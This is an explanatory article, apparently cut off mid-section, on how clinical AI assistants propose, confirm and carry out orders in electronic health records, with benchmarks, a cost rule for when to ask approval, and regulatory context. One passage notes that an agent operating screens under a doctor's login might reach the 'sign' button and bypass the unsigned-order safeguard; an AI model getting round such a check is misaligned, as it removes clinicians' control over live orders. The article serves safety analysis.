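# Human oversight of conversational AI assistants in clinical work: how actions are proposed, confirmed, declined and repaired

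## What happens between a clinician's request and a change in the patient's record?

A conversational AI assistant for clinical work is a program that takes typed or spoken requests in ordinary language from clinicians or patients, and retrieves information from a medical record or prepares changes to it. A doctor might ask one for last week's kidney results, or tell it to order a drug, refer a patient to a specialist or reply to a patient's message. Answering a question doesn't change the record. Orders, referrals and messages cause other people to act, so developers commonly have a person review these actions before they are carried out. The assistant first prepares a proposal, which is an action specified in full, including details such as the dose and time, but not yet carried out. It then waits at the confirmation step for the reviewer, often the same doctor who made the request, to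 approve, edit or decline the proposal.

Before the reviewer sees a proposal, the software has picked a patient, looked up only some of the results, and filled gaps in the request with assumptions. The proposal can look sensible even when one of these steps was wrong.

### Records, orders and signatures

Hospitals keep patients' data in an electronic health record (EHR), and clinicians use the same software to order tests and drugs. Other programs can read data from the EHR, such as a blood result, or write to it, which changes the record, for instance by adding a note or an order. Orders need the most care because people act on them. Once a pharmacist has dispensed a drug and a nurse has given it, deleting the order does not undo the dose.

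Outside software commonly reaches the EHR through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). *HL7® FHIR*, a page on the US government's health IT website, describes it as a widely used standard for exchanging health information. HL7, which maintains the standard, explains it to clinicians as a room full of filing cabinets with a clerk at the door. Each kind of information has its own form, called a resource. There are forms for patients, observations such as lab results and vital signs, medication requests, and service requests, which cover tests and procedures. A program hands the clerk a slip naming the operation it needs. "Search" returns copies of the forms that match some criteria, and "read" returns the current page from a particular folder. "Create" adds a new folder, and "update" puts a new page on top of the old ones, which are kept as history.

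HL7 leaves user interfaces and workflows outside the scope of FHIR, so the standard doesn't require an assistant to ask anyone before it sends a "create" request to the server. That requirement has to come from the EHR, the assistant's developers or the hospital.

FHIR does provide a way to store an order before it takes effect. HL7's *Medicationrequest status*, the list of states that a medication order can be in, defines a draft as a prescription that is not yet "actionable" because it may be unfinished or may still need sign-off, verification or automatic checks. An active order is one that people can act on. In the NHS's *Implementation guidance for populating and consuming the FHIR MedicationRequest resource*, a draft is work in progress inside the hospital's prescribing system, and the pharmacy has not received it. Clinicians also call such an order "pended", and it has no effect until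 an authorised clinician signs it. The HL7 list also has a status for orders entered in error, with a warning that the patient may already have taken some of the drug.

Signing is also one of the last points at which software can flag a problem with an order. HL7's *Order Sign* describes a signal that the EHR sends to decision-support software when a clinician is ready to sign, while the order is still a draft. The signal includes the dose, quantity and route.

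EHR vendors differ in how strictly they limit outside software to drafting orders. Epic, which sells one of the main hospital record systems in the United States, catalogues the connections open to other software in *By Interface Type*. The catalogue includes FHIR calls for reading signed medication orders, but its only FHIR calls for creating medication orders create unsigned ones. The same is true of ordinary orders for tests and procedures. In Elation Health's record system, which has its own interface, a single field in the request determines whether a new medication order is signed at once or saved as an unsigned draft, according to the company's *The Medication Object*.

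Whether the EHR accepts only drafts or also signed orders makes a large difference to oversight. If it accepts only drafts, an assistant that skips its own confirmation step leaves a stray draft that somebody still has to sign before it takes effect. If it accepts signed orders, one wrong field value is enough to make an order live, and the assistant's confirmation step may be the only safeguard.

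### From fixed commands to agents

Older assistants could do only what a developer had defined in advance. The developer wrote a list of intents, such as "show latest result", and gave each one sample phrasings and blanks for details such as the names of the test and the patient. When a user spoke or typed, the software compared the sentence with the samples, picked the closest intent, filled in the blanks and ran the one piece of code attached to that intent. If nothing matched, the software returned an apology or a request to rephrase.

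Health chatbots for the public developed in the same way. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (Fu, Burns and colleagues, 2026) says that most earlier chatbots in the field chose each reply from a predefined list, which gave researchers a high degree of control but made conversations stiff. Even among the 43 studies of AI chatbots in the review, 23 relied on no-code platforms such as Google Dialogflow and IBM Watson, where developers typically build chatbots by defining intents.

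The Vanderbilt EHR Voice Assistant (VEVA), built before large language models were available, applied this design to clinicians' requests. A doctor would say something like "VEVA, give me the last A1C for Mr. Smith" (A1C is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months). VEVA turned the speech into text, a commercial language engine mapped the text to a command that the EHR could execute, and the command ran through FHIR and other interfaces. VEVA then returned the answer as speech, text or a graph.

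Fourteen clinicians at Vanderbilt's paediatric endocrinology clinic, ten of them physicians, tried six guided interactions with VEVA in their own words. They asked for a summary of the patient, A1C, weight, blood pressure and overdue health checks, and received one alert about a thyroid test. VEVA misunderstood some requests and read the "I" in "Type I diabetes" aloud as a letter instead of a number. The clinicians still gave it a mean score of 81 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on which scores above 68 are above average, and nine of the fourteen were willing to use it as it was.

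That tolerance makes sense for lookups. If a doctor asks for A1C and hears a blood pressure, the mistake is obvious and wastes only a few seconds. Three of the clinicians wanted to place orders from the health-check summary, and the same rate of misunderstanding would have been more serious for orders. The trial was also small, in one specialty at one hospital, and the developers chose the tasks. Lookup assistants have since moved to generative AI. Oracle's Chart Review Agent, for example, answers questions such as whether a patient ever had a rash from penicillin, with links to the parts of the record it used.

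A language-model agent works differently from VEVA. It receives an instruction and a list of tools with a description of each. The model then writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and input values. An ordinary program executes the call and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write the next call. This repeats until the model ends the task, and no developer sets the order of the calls in advance.

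Chen, Postelnik and colleagues describe an agent of this kind in *MedAgentBench v2*. It could search for patients, lab observations, vital signs, diagnoses, procedures and medication orders. It could also record vital signs and create medication and service requests. It had a calculator, because language models make arithmetic mistakes, and a tool for returning the final answer. In an earlier version of the agent, the model had to write raw web requests to the EHR, and these were often malformed, so Chen and colleagues gave it a separate, structured tool for each kind of request. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a newer test built on real consultation cases, involves the same sequence of retrieving, reasoning, acting and documenting.

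Some designs fall in between. *MedicalOS* (Zhu and Wu, 2025) describes an agent that translates plain language into predefined healthcare commands, such as retrieving a history or making a referral. The model still chooses the commands and their order, but it can use only the predefined ones. A product can also add a routing stage, which identifies the type of request and passes it to the component that can handle it. If that component is a language model that plans steps and calls tools, it is the back-end agent.

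A developer can test every action of an assistant that has a fixed list of intents, but can list only an agent's tools, not every sequence in which it might use them. An error in an early step may also leave no trace in the last one. Chen and colleagues asked their agent to stop all of a patient's drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm by prolonging the QT interval. It cancelled one order for the anti-nausea drug ondansetron but missed another, because the second order had no drug code and named the drug only in free text. A reviewer looking at that proposal would have seen a correct cancellation, but not the order the agent had missed.

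### "Replace her potassium"

In this fictional example, a hospital doctor on a morning round types "replace her potassium". Potassium in the blood keeps the heart's rhythm steady, and too little or too much is dangerous. Laboratories in the United States report it in milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L), and clinicians also dose it in milliequivalents. The patient's latest result, from five o'clock that morning, is 3.2 mEq/L.

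The dosing rule comes from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 test tasks for agents working in a simulated EHR, and it is a benchmark rule, not medical guidance. Potassium below 3.5 counts as low. For every 0.1 mEq/L below 3.5, the agent should order 10 mEq of potassium by mouth:

dose in mEq = 10 × (3.5 − latest potassium) ÷ 0.1

Her result is 0.3 below the threshold, or three steps of 0.1, so the dose is 30 mEq. The benchmark task also requires a repeat blood test at 8 am the next day.

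The assistant receives typed requests directly, while a speech recogniser first converts spoken ones to text. The assistant then has to work out which patient the clinician means by "her". It can use the patient whose chart is open on the screen, because the EHR can pass it the identity of both the user and the patient. VEVA got both identities this way. In MedAgentBench's potassium task, the agent does not need this step because the instruction includes the patient's number.

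The assistant next identifies the intent, which here is to order a drug and not, for example, to report a lab value. The doctor's three words don't specify which potassium product to give, whether to give it by mouth or by drip, how much, when, or whether to test again afterwards. The assistant can fill in some of these details from the record and some from a hospital protocol. For the rest, it must ask the doctor or assume. Zhu and Wu point out that turning a clinician's language into commands often means inferring what the person wanted and supplying defaults. They argue that software developers can make something first and fix it later, but that this habit is a substantial risk in medicine.

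The instructions for Chen and colleagues' agent stated that everything it needed was in the EHR and barred it from asking the user clarifying questions. In one task, the agent had to find a patient's last A1C result and order a new test if the result was more than a year old. Some patients had no result, and the task could reasonably be read as calling for a new test or not. Unable to ask which was meant, the agent ordered the test in some of these cases and not in others.

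Once the request is clear enough, the assistant routes it to a back-end agent that can place orders, which then gathers data. For potassium, the agent searches the patient's observations for the code for a serum potassium test and takes the most recent value with its date. It needs this value to fill in the dose, so an agent goes back and forth between filling in the details of a request and gathering data. It then calculates the dose by subtracting and multiplying, and proposes two writes, a medication request for 30 mEq of oral potassium and a service request for a serum potassium test at 8 am the next day.

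The process should pause here, before the record changes, so that the doctor can approve both orders, change the dose, drop the repeat test or decline everything. The agent in *MedAgentBench v2* had no tool for pausing to get approval, because the test measures what an agent does by itself. For real use, Chen and colleagues recommend that agents present new and discontinued medication orders as suggestions and leave the decision to physicians.

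After approval, the agent sends the two requests to the EHR. If the system accepts only unsigned orders, they arrive as drafts that the doctor still has to sign, which gives her a second look. In other systems, her "yes" in the chat window may double as the signature. The assistant then reports the result, which it should base on the EHR's response rather than on the agent's attempt. Even a signed order may not be complete. In Elation Health's system, an electronic prescription normally moves through "sending" and "sent" before it is "complete", and it can end in failure, error or denial, each of which a person needs to follow up.

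The chain can break at every step. For this one request:

| Step | How it can break |
|---|---|
| Receive the words | Speech recognition drops a word, and "don't replace" becomes "replace". |
| Identify the patient | The open chart belongs to the previous patient on the round. |
| Work out the intent | "Replace" comes out as "swap her potassium tablets for another brand". |
| Fill in the details | The default is a tablet, and she cannot swallow. |
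| Route the request | It goes to a component that can search the record but cannot place orders. |
| Gather data | The search returns yesterday's 3.2 and misses this morning's 4.1. |
| Form the proposal | A decimal slip turns 30 mEq into 300. |
| Wait for the answer | A "yes" to some other question counts as approval. |
| Write to the record | The EHR saves the drug order but rejects the repeat test. |
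| Report back | The assistant announces two orders when the record holds one. |

One of the failures Chen and colleagues observed occurred in this task. The agent was told to check the potassium, order replacement if it was low, and "pair this order" with a blood test the next morning. The agent first wrote out a plan, as its instructions required, but planned to order the morning test whether or not the potassium was low. As a result, patients with normal potassium got an unwanted blood test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a human reader might have made the same mistake. They also report a worse mistake in earlier runs, when the agent ordered the potassium itself whatever the result.

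Chen and colleagues let the agent keep short written notes on past failures, which were added to its instructions for later tasks. A note about the A1C task stopped the agent from ordering the unneeded potassium test, even though the note didn't mention potassium. This unintended effect was helpful, but others could be harmful, and Chen and colleagues want physicians to check what such an agent is learning and every note to be traceable to the correction behind it. They add that the benchmark's instructions are far more explicit than what clinicians write, which is much closer to "Replace her potassium." They considered interpreting such requests reliably to be still an open problem.

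### A correct dose by whose rule?

The benchmark's rule sets the dose at 30 milliequivalents (mEq), but a real hospital might choose differently. Houston Methodist's *Outpatient Electrolyte Replacement* (2026), an order form for outpatient infusions, allows potassium replacement only if the blood potassium is below 3.5, the lab results are recent and the creatinine is below 1.5. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Failing kidneys also clear potassium slowly, so an ordinary dose can push the level too high. The benchmark's rule doesn't check kidney function, so it would still give 30 mEq if the patient on the morning round had a creatinine of 2.0. A proposal that showed only her potassium and the dose would give the doctor no reason to hesitate.

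The thresholds differ as well. For a potassium between 3.5 and 3.7, Houston Methodist's *Acute Care Electrolyte Replacement* (2026) calls for 20 mEq by drip and a new blood test eight hours after the full dose, while the benchmark rule calls for neither.

A preprint from June 2026, *Don’t stop the heart*, criticizes the benchmark on these grounds. It argues that a single rule does not reflect the complexity of a treatment in which small dosing errors can cause a lethal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. A panel of clinicians wrote a dosing guideline and 20 cases, and the researchers ran GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model from 2025, on each case three times. Average accuracy was 45% without the guideline and 65% with it, and the model expressed high confidence in every answer. Stronger models have come out since, so the accuracy figures are already dated, but the findings on clinician agreement will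 stay relevant longer. When 54 outside clinicians reviewed the panel's recommendations, they agreed strongly or somewhat in 66.8% of the evaluations. A doctor who changes 30 mEq to 40 at the confirmation step may be catching an error, or may simply treat low potassium differently from whoever wrote the rule, and a log that records only "edited" does not show which.

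## Which actions need a person's approval, and who answers for them?

A hospital that installs an assistant has to decide which of the assistant's actions need a person's approval. The simplest policy, requiring approval for every action, takes up clinicians' time, and a clinician who has confirmed forty harmless actions in a morning may read the next one too quickly. If the assistant never asks, its errors reach the record unchecked.

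### Four levels of autonomy

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts large language models in medicine into four levels by what the system may do. An L0 system gives general information, such as what an MRI scan is, but no advice about a particular patient. An L1 system extracts and combines information, such as the medication list from a discharge note. An L2 system makes recommendations about a particular patient, such as whether an MRI is appropriate, but calls no tools and changes nothing in the record. An L3 agent plans and calls tools under supervision. It can gather earlier results, draft the MRI order and queue it for a clinician to sign.

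Ye and colleagues want to go beyond L2 because a system that gives only advice leaves clinicians to turn the text into orders and messages themselves, which adds work and can introduce copying errors. They would let an L3 agent draft and queue these orders and messages, but a clinician must independently review them before they are carried out. They expect that later systems could carry out some low-risk steps without asking each time, provided that the hospital has approved those steps in advance and has explicit policies and fine-grained access controls.

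The levels describe systems, so they don't define which steps are low-risk. The same L3 agent might draft a follow-up appointment and an opioid prescription, and a hospital could reasonably treat the two differently.

### Harm and reversibility

Two tests help to place an action. One is how much harm it does if it is wrong, and the other is whether anybody can undo it in time. The examples here are illustrations:

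| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Chance to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat blood test | A needle stick and a small cost | Until someone draws the blood |
| Referral to a specialist | Weeks of delay if it goes to the wrong clinic | Good, if someone notices |
| Message to a patient | From confusion to a wrongly stopped drug | Poor once the patient has read it |
| Potassium by drip | A lethal disturbance of the heart's rhythm | None for the part already infused |

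The referral shows why the second test needs care: an action that is easy to undo may still go uncorrected. Cancelling a misdirected referral takes a few minutes, but someone has to notice the error first. The patient may assume that the specialist will call, while the doctor assumes that the specialist already has, in which case neither is looking for an error.

An order saved as a draft can be reversed until somebody signs it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) list bounded permissions and error recovery among the things agents need more of as they take on sequences of clinical steps. Permissions limit the harm an agent can do, and the hospital then relies on error recovery to reverse what it can.

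### A rule for when to ask

The tests can be combined with the agent's accuracy in one inequality. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a validated clinical rule. Asking is worthwhile when:

(1 − p)(1 − m)C > a

Here p is the chance the proposal is right, m is the share of wrong proposals the reviewer misses, C is the loss from a wrong action, and a is the loss from asking. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)C. If it asks, the hospital loses a every time and still bears the loss from errors the reviewer misses, so the expected loss is a + (1 − p)mC. Subtracting the second from the first gives the rule.

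A repeat potassium test added to a blood draw that will happen anyway is a low-risk action. Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time, the reviewer catches 70% of its errors, a needless test wastes five minutes of clinician time and a question takes half a minute. Minutes are a crude measure of harm to a patient, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Asking would save an average of 0.05 × 0.7 × 5 = 0.175 minutes by preventing needless tests, which is less than the 0.5 minutes the question takes, so the agent should place the order without asking.

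For potassium given by drip, the agent is right 98% of the time and the reviewer still misses 30% of errors, but a wrong order loses 10,000 minutes (C) and a proper check takes two. Asking therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 10,000 = 140 minutes per order, far more than the check takes, so the agent should ask. Asking would stop being worthwhile only if the agent were right more than about 99.97% of the time. The agent should ask about the drip but not the blood test, even though it is more accurate on the drip, because C is 2,000 times larger.

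C depends on how easily a mistake can be reversed. Suppose colleagues catch nine out of ten misdirected referrals and spend ten minutes correcting each, but the tenth leads to a late diagnosis whose harm is counted as 20,000 minutes. Then C is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20,000, or about 2,000 minutes, nearly all of it from the uncaught case.

When m is high, an action can pass the test for asking and still be dangerous after somebody has approved it. Suppose that the reviewer of the potassium drip misses 95% of wrong proposals. The left side falls to 10, which is still more than 2, so the question is worth asking. But the expected loss without a question was 200 minutes per order, and the reviewer's catches remove only 10 of them. A more careful reviewer, who misses 30%, would remove 140.

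When m is high, a hospital needs safeguards that don't depend on the reviewer's attention, such as a dose limit in the software or a separate check by a pharmacist. A dose limit that blocks half of the wrong potassium orders would cut the expected loss from 200 to 100 even if the reviewer caught nothing. At an m of 0.995, the left side drops to 1 and, under the rule, the agent shouldn't ask for confirmation. It still shouldn't give potassium on its own, because the confirmation step has stopped working. The hospital should find another safeguard or take the action away from the agent. Clinicians in experiments have missed a substantial share of planted errors, so this is a realistic concern.

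The rule also treats each question as separate, although trivial questions may do most of their harm by making the doctor less attentive to the serious ones that follow. If the agent asks about twenty repeat blood tests a day that it should have ordered by itself, the questions alone waste 6.5 minutes. But if they also raise the doctor's m for that day's one potassium drip from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected loss on the drip goes up by 40 minutes.

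Finally, p should be the chance that this particular proposal is right, not the agent's average accuracy. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent might estimate it. At each step, the model in the paper's agent, Decision2Care, gives a probability for every option, such as each possible test or diagnosis, instead of writing out its reasoning. Fixed rules then turn the probabilities into actions. Across 546 past emergency admissions, the agent got 86.5% of diagnoses right. In the 49.3% of admissions where it was most confident, it was right 98.5% of the time, which implies about 75% in the rest. A hospital could ask for closer review of the less confident half.

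Ye and colleagues also prefer a system that acts on 20% of cases with 99% accuracy to one that acts on 80% of cases with 80% accuracy. Out of 1,000 cases, the cautious system makes two errors and hands 800 cases to people. The other makes 160 errors, and nobody knows which cases they are in. An agent should still ask about dangerous actions even when its confidence is high. At 98.5% confidence, the left side for the potassium drip is 105.

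### What the products of late 2026 may do

In September 2026, OpenAI launched a link between ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for medical organisations, and Epic's record system. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) suggests asking what has changed since the patient's last visit, or which recent lab results to look at before an appointment. Both requests are L1 work. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes the connection as currently read-only, so it can't update records, place orders or message patients. Clinicians remain responsible for checking the record and making decisions about care.

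An assistant with read-only access still carries some risk. In OpenAI's evaluation, physicians gave 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses, including medication review, and rated 99.1% of responses safe, which leaves about 39 ratings that were not "safe". A doctor who believes a wrong summary may enter the wrong order herself, and a confirmation step in the assistant would not stop her because the assistant did not propose the order.

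Duke University's health system runs a similar tool called Scout, which answers questions about one patient's record and links every claim to its source. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over eleven months. Scout doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment, which places it at L1. Its users also asked it to evaluate information and draft notes, so a hospital should look at users' requests as well as the specification to determine a tool's level in practice.

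Oracle's products reach L3. Oracle (2026) announced in February that its Clinical AI Agent listens to appointments in the United States and drafts orders for lab tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions, and follow-up visits. A physician then reviews and approves them. To fill in an order, the agent draws on the patient's earlier orders, the physician's favourites and the organisation's preferences. This should save a lot of typing, but it may also make a wrong draft harder to spot, because the draft will look like the orders the physician usually writes.

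Heidi, a company that began with software for writing up consultations, launched agents in October 2026. According to *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026), a clinician describes a task in plain language, and the agent makes a plan, works in the practice's software and presents finished drafts for sign-off, without asking questions along the way. Clinicians can also save a task as a "routine" that runs on a schedule across many patients, for example to find overdue screening tests. Routines are also L3, but the reviewer may have to check many drafts at once about patients she isn't currently thinking about.

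Heidi says it supports about 2.8 million patient interactions a week, and Pennic reports that these produce about 10 million follow-up tasks, or between three and four per visit. If agents drafted all of them and each draft took thirty seconds to check, clinicians would spend about 83,000 hours a week checking. That is just under two minutes per visit, which would be harder to fit in when a clinic is running late.

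Epic's plans are harder to assign to a level. Its Agent Factory lets health systems build their own agents without writing code. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* reports that early adopters already use it and that Epic will make it widely available in 2027. One of them, ECU Health, built an agent that summarises requests to transfer patients, which is L1 work. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) describes another capability that lets Epic's agents perform tasks in other companies' applications.

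Epic also plans to let outside agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI programs to reach external data and tools. Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reports that an Epic executive promised incoming and outgoing connections on the same timetable, without naming the clinical functions that outside agents could use. The level of oversight needed will depend on those functions. Brendan Keeler, an interoperability specialist on the same panel, said that "MCP is just an API", meaning that it can reach only what the record system makes accessible. If Epic continues to accept only unsigned orders from outside software, an outside agent could draft orders but not execute them.

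Keeler also pointed out that software that operates the screens as a person would can sometimes reach more of a workflow than software that uses official connections. Heidi's agents can work this way across several programs. An agent that clicks through the record under a doctor's login might be able to reach the "sign" button, which is unavailable through the official connection. A hospital that relies on unsigned orders as its safeguard should check whether an agent can sign them.

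### MIRA and the case for fewer confirmations

None of these makers describes an agent that prescribes without a person's approval, but an agent has done so in a simulation. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that handles an emergency department visit from the first question to the decision to admit. MIRA worked in a sandbox, a closed record system cut off from real care.

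The researchers used 574 past cases from a Boston hospital, covering eight diagnoses such as appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. A second language model played the patient and answered only from the recorded history. MIRA had 11 tools with more than 85,000 options in total. When it ordered a test, the server returned the result from the real patient's record. It could also prescribe drugs, schedule surgery and arrange admission, and no person approved any of these steps. The software restricted many fields to valid options, so MIRA could not, for example, order a blood test that doesn't exist.

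Two groups of physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patients and available information as MIRA. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of them correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a mixed group of four residents and two board-certified physicians. MIRA's prescribing also followed guidelines more often, by about 35 percentage points on average. A physician who checked MIRA's output for 56 patients found no severe drug interactions, no doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys and no allergy conflicts. In a separate test with 80 cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs), a modified MIRA admitted every patient who needed admission, along with some who could have gone home.

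The best argument for fewer confirmations starts from those results. If an agent diagnoses better than the doctor who has to approve its work, the doctor will sometimes "correct" a proposal that was right. The rule above leaves this out. Let f be the share of correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly changes, and L the cost of each such change. Asking is then worthwhile only when:

(1 − p)(1 − m)C > a + pfL

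Suppose an agent is right 88% of the time, and its reviewer misses half of its errors and spoils a tenth of its correct proposals. If each wrong action loses 1,000 minutes, whoever causes it, her catches save an average of 60 minutes per proposal and her wrong changes lose 88, not counting the time her review takes. Patients would then do better without her review. Asking her about fewer proposals would also leave her more attention for the dangerous ones.

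This is a serious argument, but MIRA's results don't include the numbers it depends on. Ferber and colleagues had the physicians in the comparison diagnose cases themselves, not review MIRA's proposals, so the study measured neither m nor f. A doctor who doesn't think of pulmonary embolism may still recognise it when an agent suggests it, and she may notice a wrong dose in a treatment plan she wouldn't have come up with.

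The comparison with physicians also has weaknesses, and Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models* covers several. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the doctors, and that the extra information could explain some of its lead. Ferber and colleagues report that MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests on record, against 28.3% for the board-certified group. Julie Jacko of the University of Edinburgh points out that several measures compare decisions with the care the Boston hospital documented, so they reward an agent for reproducing past behaviour, which isn't always the best care. She also considers the physician group small.

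Simulated patients also make history-taking easier, because the model answers from a tidy written history, whereas real patients may forget to mention their tablets or leave out an important symptom. Every patient in the main test had one of eight diseases, while a real emergency department also sees people who have none of them.

For the confirmation step, the prescribing results matter more than the diagnoses. Finding no severe interaction in 56 patients is reassuring, but the true rate could still be about one patient in twenty. Among the 468 prescriptions for those patients, 11 had a wrong dose number and 15 had a wrong route, such as by mouth instead of by vein, which is about one wrong route for every four patients. If 3% of prescriptions have a wrong route, a reviewer misses 30% of errors and a check takes two minutes, then under the original rule the assistant should ask whenever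 a wrong route would be worse than losing about 95 minutes, as many would be.

MIRA's underlying models are now old. Bao and colleagues tested a successor, MIRA-v2, with three newer models on 546 admissions covering 12 diseases, and it diagnosed 86.1% to 91.7% of them correctly, depending on the model. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, was right in at least 98% of appendicitis and pancreatitis cases but only 53.3% of pneumonia cases, a sample of only 21. A hospital that stopped requiring confirmation because of the 91.7% average would also lose that check on pneumonia diagnoses.

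MIRA does support treating tests and drugs differently. An agent that orders a few unnecessary blood tests does limited harm, and having a doctor approve each test adds little. Prescriptions and surgery should keep their confirmation step. Ferber and colleagues expect early use to focus on narrow, high-volume tasks, such as reconciling the drugs a patient takes at home, "under explicit physician review".

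### What the rules ask of the reviewer

In the United States, the central legal question is whether an assistant counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must work with medical information and support recommendations to a health professional, but must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't "rely primarily" on the software.

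The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies this test. The professional needs to know what the software is for, which data it used, how it works in general terms and what its limits are. Software for urgent decisions has trouble passing because the user has no time to check the basis for its recommendations. The revision also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This matters for assistants because they normally propose one order without alternatives.

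An assistant that only transcribes "30 milliequivalents of potassium by mouth" is close to an order form. One that receives "replace her potassium" and picks the dose is making a recommendation, and the doctor must be able to see how it chose the dose. If it then carries out the order by itself, it has gone beyond supporting a recommendation and the exemption no longer fits, so the maker would have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, as some makers of patient-facing software do. McGuireWoods' *A pathway for clinical AI developers opens* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared one such piece of software in June, from a company called UpDoc.

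The FDA's test is based on the product's design and intended use, so it can establish that a doctor is able to review the basis for an order, but not that she does so when busy. A language model's written explanation may also leave out the findings that led to its decision, so a reviewer could check the explanation carefully without checking the real basis.

Bao and colleagues designed Decision2Care to address that problem. It records the probability of every option at every step, and it is fast enough for a reviewer to remove a test result and run the case again. In one patient whose gallbladder had already been removed, it initially favoured gallbladder inflammation, with a probability of 0.89. The probability of pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis, was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. In pancreatitis cases, leaving out two blood tests for pancreatic enzymes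 reduced accuracy by 54 percentage points, while leaving out the imaging reports had no effect. The agent was confident but wrong in four cases, and Bao and colleagues traced each error to a single imaging report. This kind of record is well suited to investigating a decision afterwards, but the study didn't test whether a doctor with two minutes could use it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

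Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, rather than approval of every action, so it could allow an agent to order routine blood tests by itself. The article explicitly requires case-by-case confirmation for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. The duties for AI in medical devices were due to apply from August 2027, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028.

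The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who build and study clinical information systems, published principles for AI in 2022. The principles aren't legally binding, but they apply to organisations as well as users. Under them, AI systems should be auditable, and the organisations that develop or deploy AI should actively supervise it, monitor and reduce its risks, and respond to complaints. On that view, a hospital is still responsible for overseeing the AI after a doctor has signed the order.

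Courts mostly examine liability after harm has occurred. In an American malpractice case, the court asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. A doctor who signed off on an action is unlikely to be fully excused because software suggested it. The hospital may be liable for its employees' conduct, and the maker for a defective product, though there is little case law on language-model agents so far. In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026 and gives injured patients a clearer claim against the maker.

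### Control or blame?

Vendors say the clinician who signs is responsible. OpenAI assigns decisions about care to clinicians, and Oracle says they "remain responsible for reviewing, editing, and signing all documentation". People disagree about what assigning responsibility this way achieves.

Defenders of the signature can point out that it can stop a wrong order. The signer often knows things about the patient that aren't in the record, and she can decline the order. Because she is personally responsible, she has a reason to read it before signing it. Patients also have a named person who must explain what happened and who can lose her licence.

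Critics reply that a person can have responsibility without control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The human closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if she had little influence on what it did. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that requirements for human oversight can make matters worse, because people often can't perform the oversight expected of them and the requirements then lend legitimacy to flawed tools. Ye and colleagues see a similar danger at L3, where busy clinicians may accept too much or ignore what the system shows them.

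The rule for when to ask shows where the two sides disagree. The control that a signature provides depends on 1 − m, the share of errors the reviewer catches, but she is formally responsible for what she signs whatever the value of m. If she misses 95% of wrong orders, she approves nineteen for each one she stops, and she is formally responsible for all nineteen. The dispute is therefore partly about m, which a hospital could measure for each type of order.

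Who should answer for an error also depends on its type. A doctor can fairly be expected to catch a tenfold overdose, because it is visible in the proposal. But she can't see an order that the agent failed to find, like the second ondansetron order in Chen and colleagues' test, unless she repeats the search herself. If she has to do that every time, the assistant saves her no work. For hidden errors like this, her signature mostly serves to assign blame, and the maker and the hospital are better able to prevent them.

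Sharing responsibility fairly would require recording more than a name and a time. Ye and colleagues want logs that trace which data an agent read, which tools it called with which values, and who approved the result. If the logs also showed how the proposal appeared on the reviewer's screen, an investigator could tell whether a careful doctor would have had reason to decline it.

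## How should an assistant present a proposed action and take the answer?

A reviewer can catch an error only if the proposal shows the details that could be wrong. When an assistant asks "Shall I replace her potassium?", the doctor can't tell whether it has the right patient, whether the dose is 30 mEq or 300, or whether it used this morning's blood result. The system can also mishandle the doctor's answer. She may press "yes" to one version of an order while the software sends another, or close the window to take a phone call and find later that the assistant counted this as a refusal.

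### What the proposal has to show

A proposed action should first identify the patient by two identifiers, such as name and date of birth. Accreditation rules in American hospitals require staff to check at least two before giving a drug, and a room number doesn't count. The proposal should show both even when the chart is open, because a clinician who says "her" may mean the previous patient on the round. The assistant should read the identifiers from the record that will receive the order. If it copies them from the conversation, the proposal could show the right name while the order goes to somebody else.

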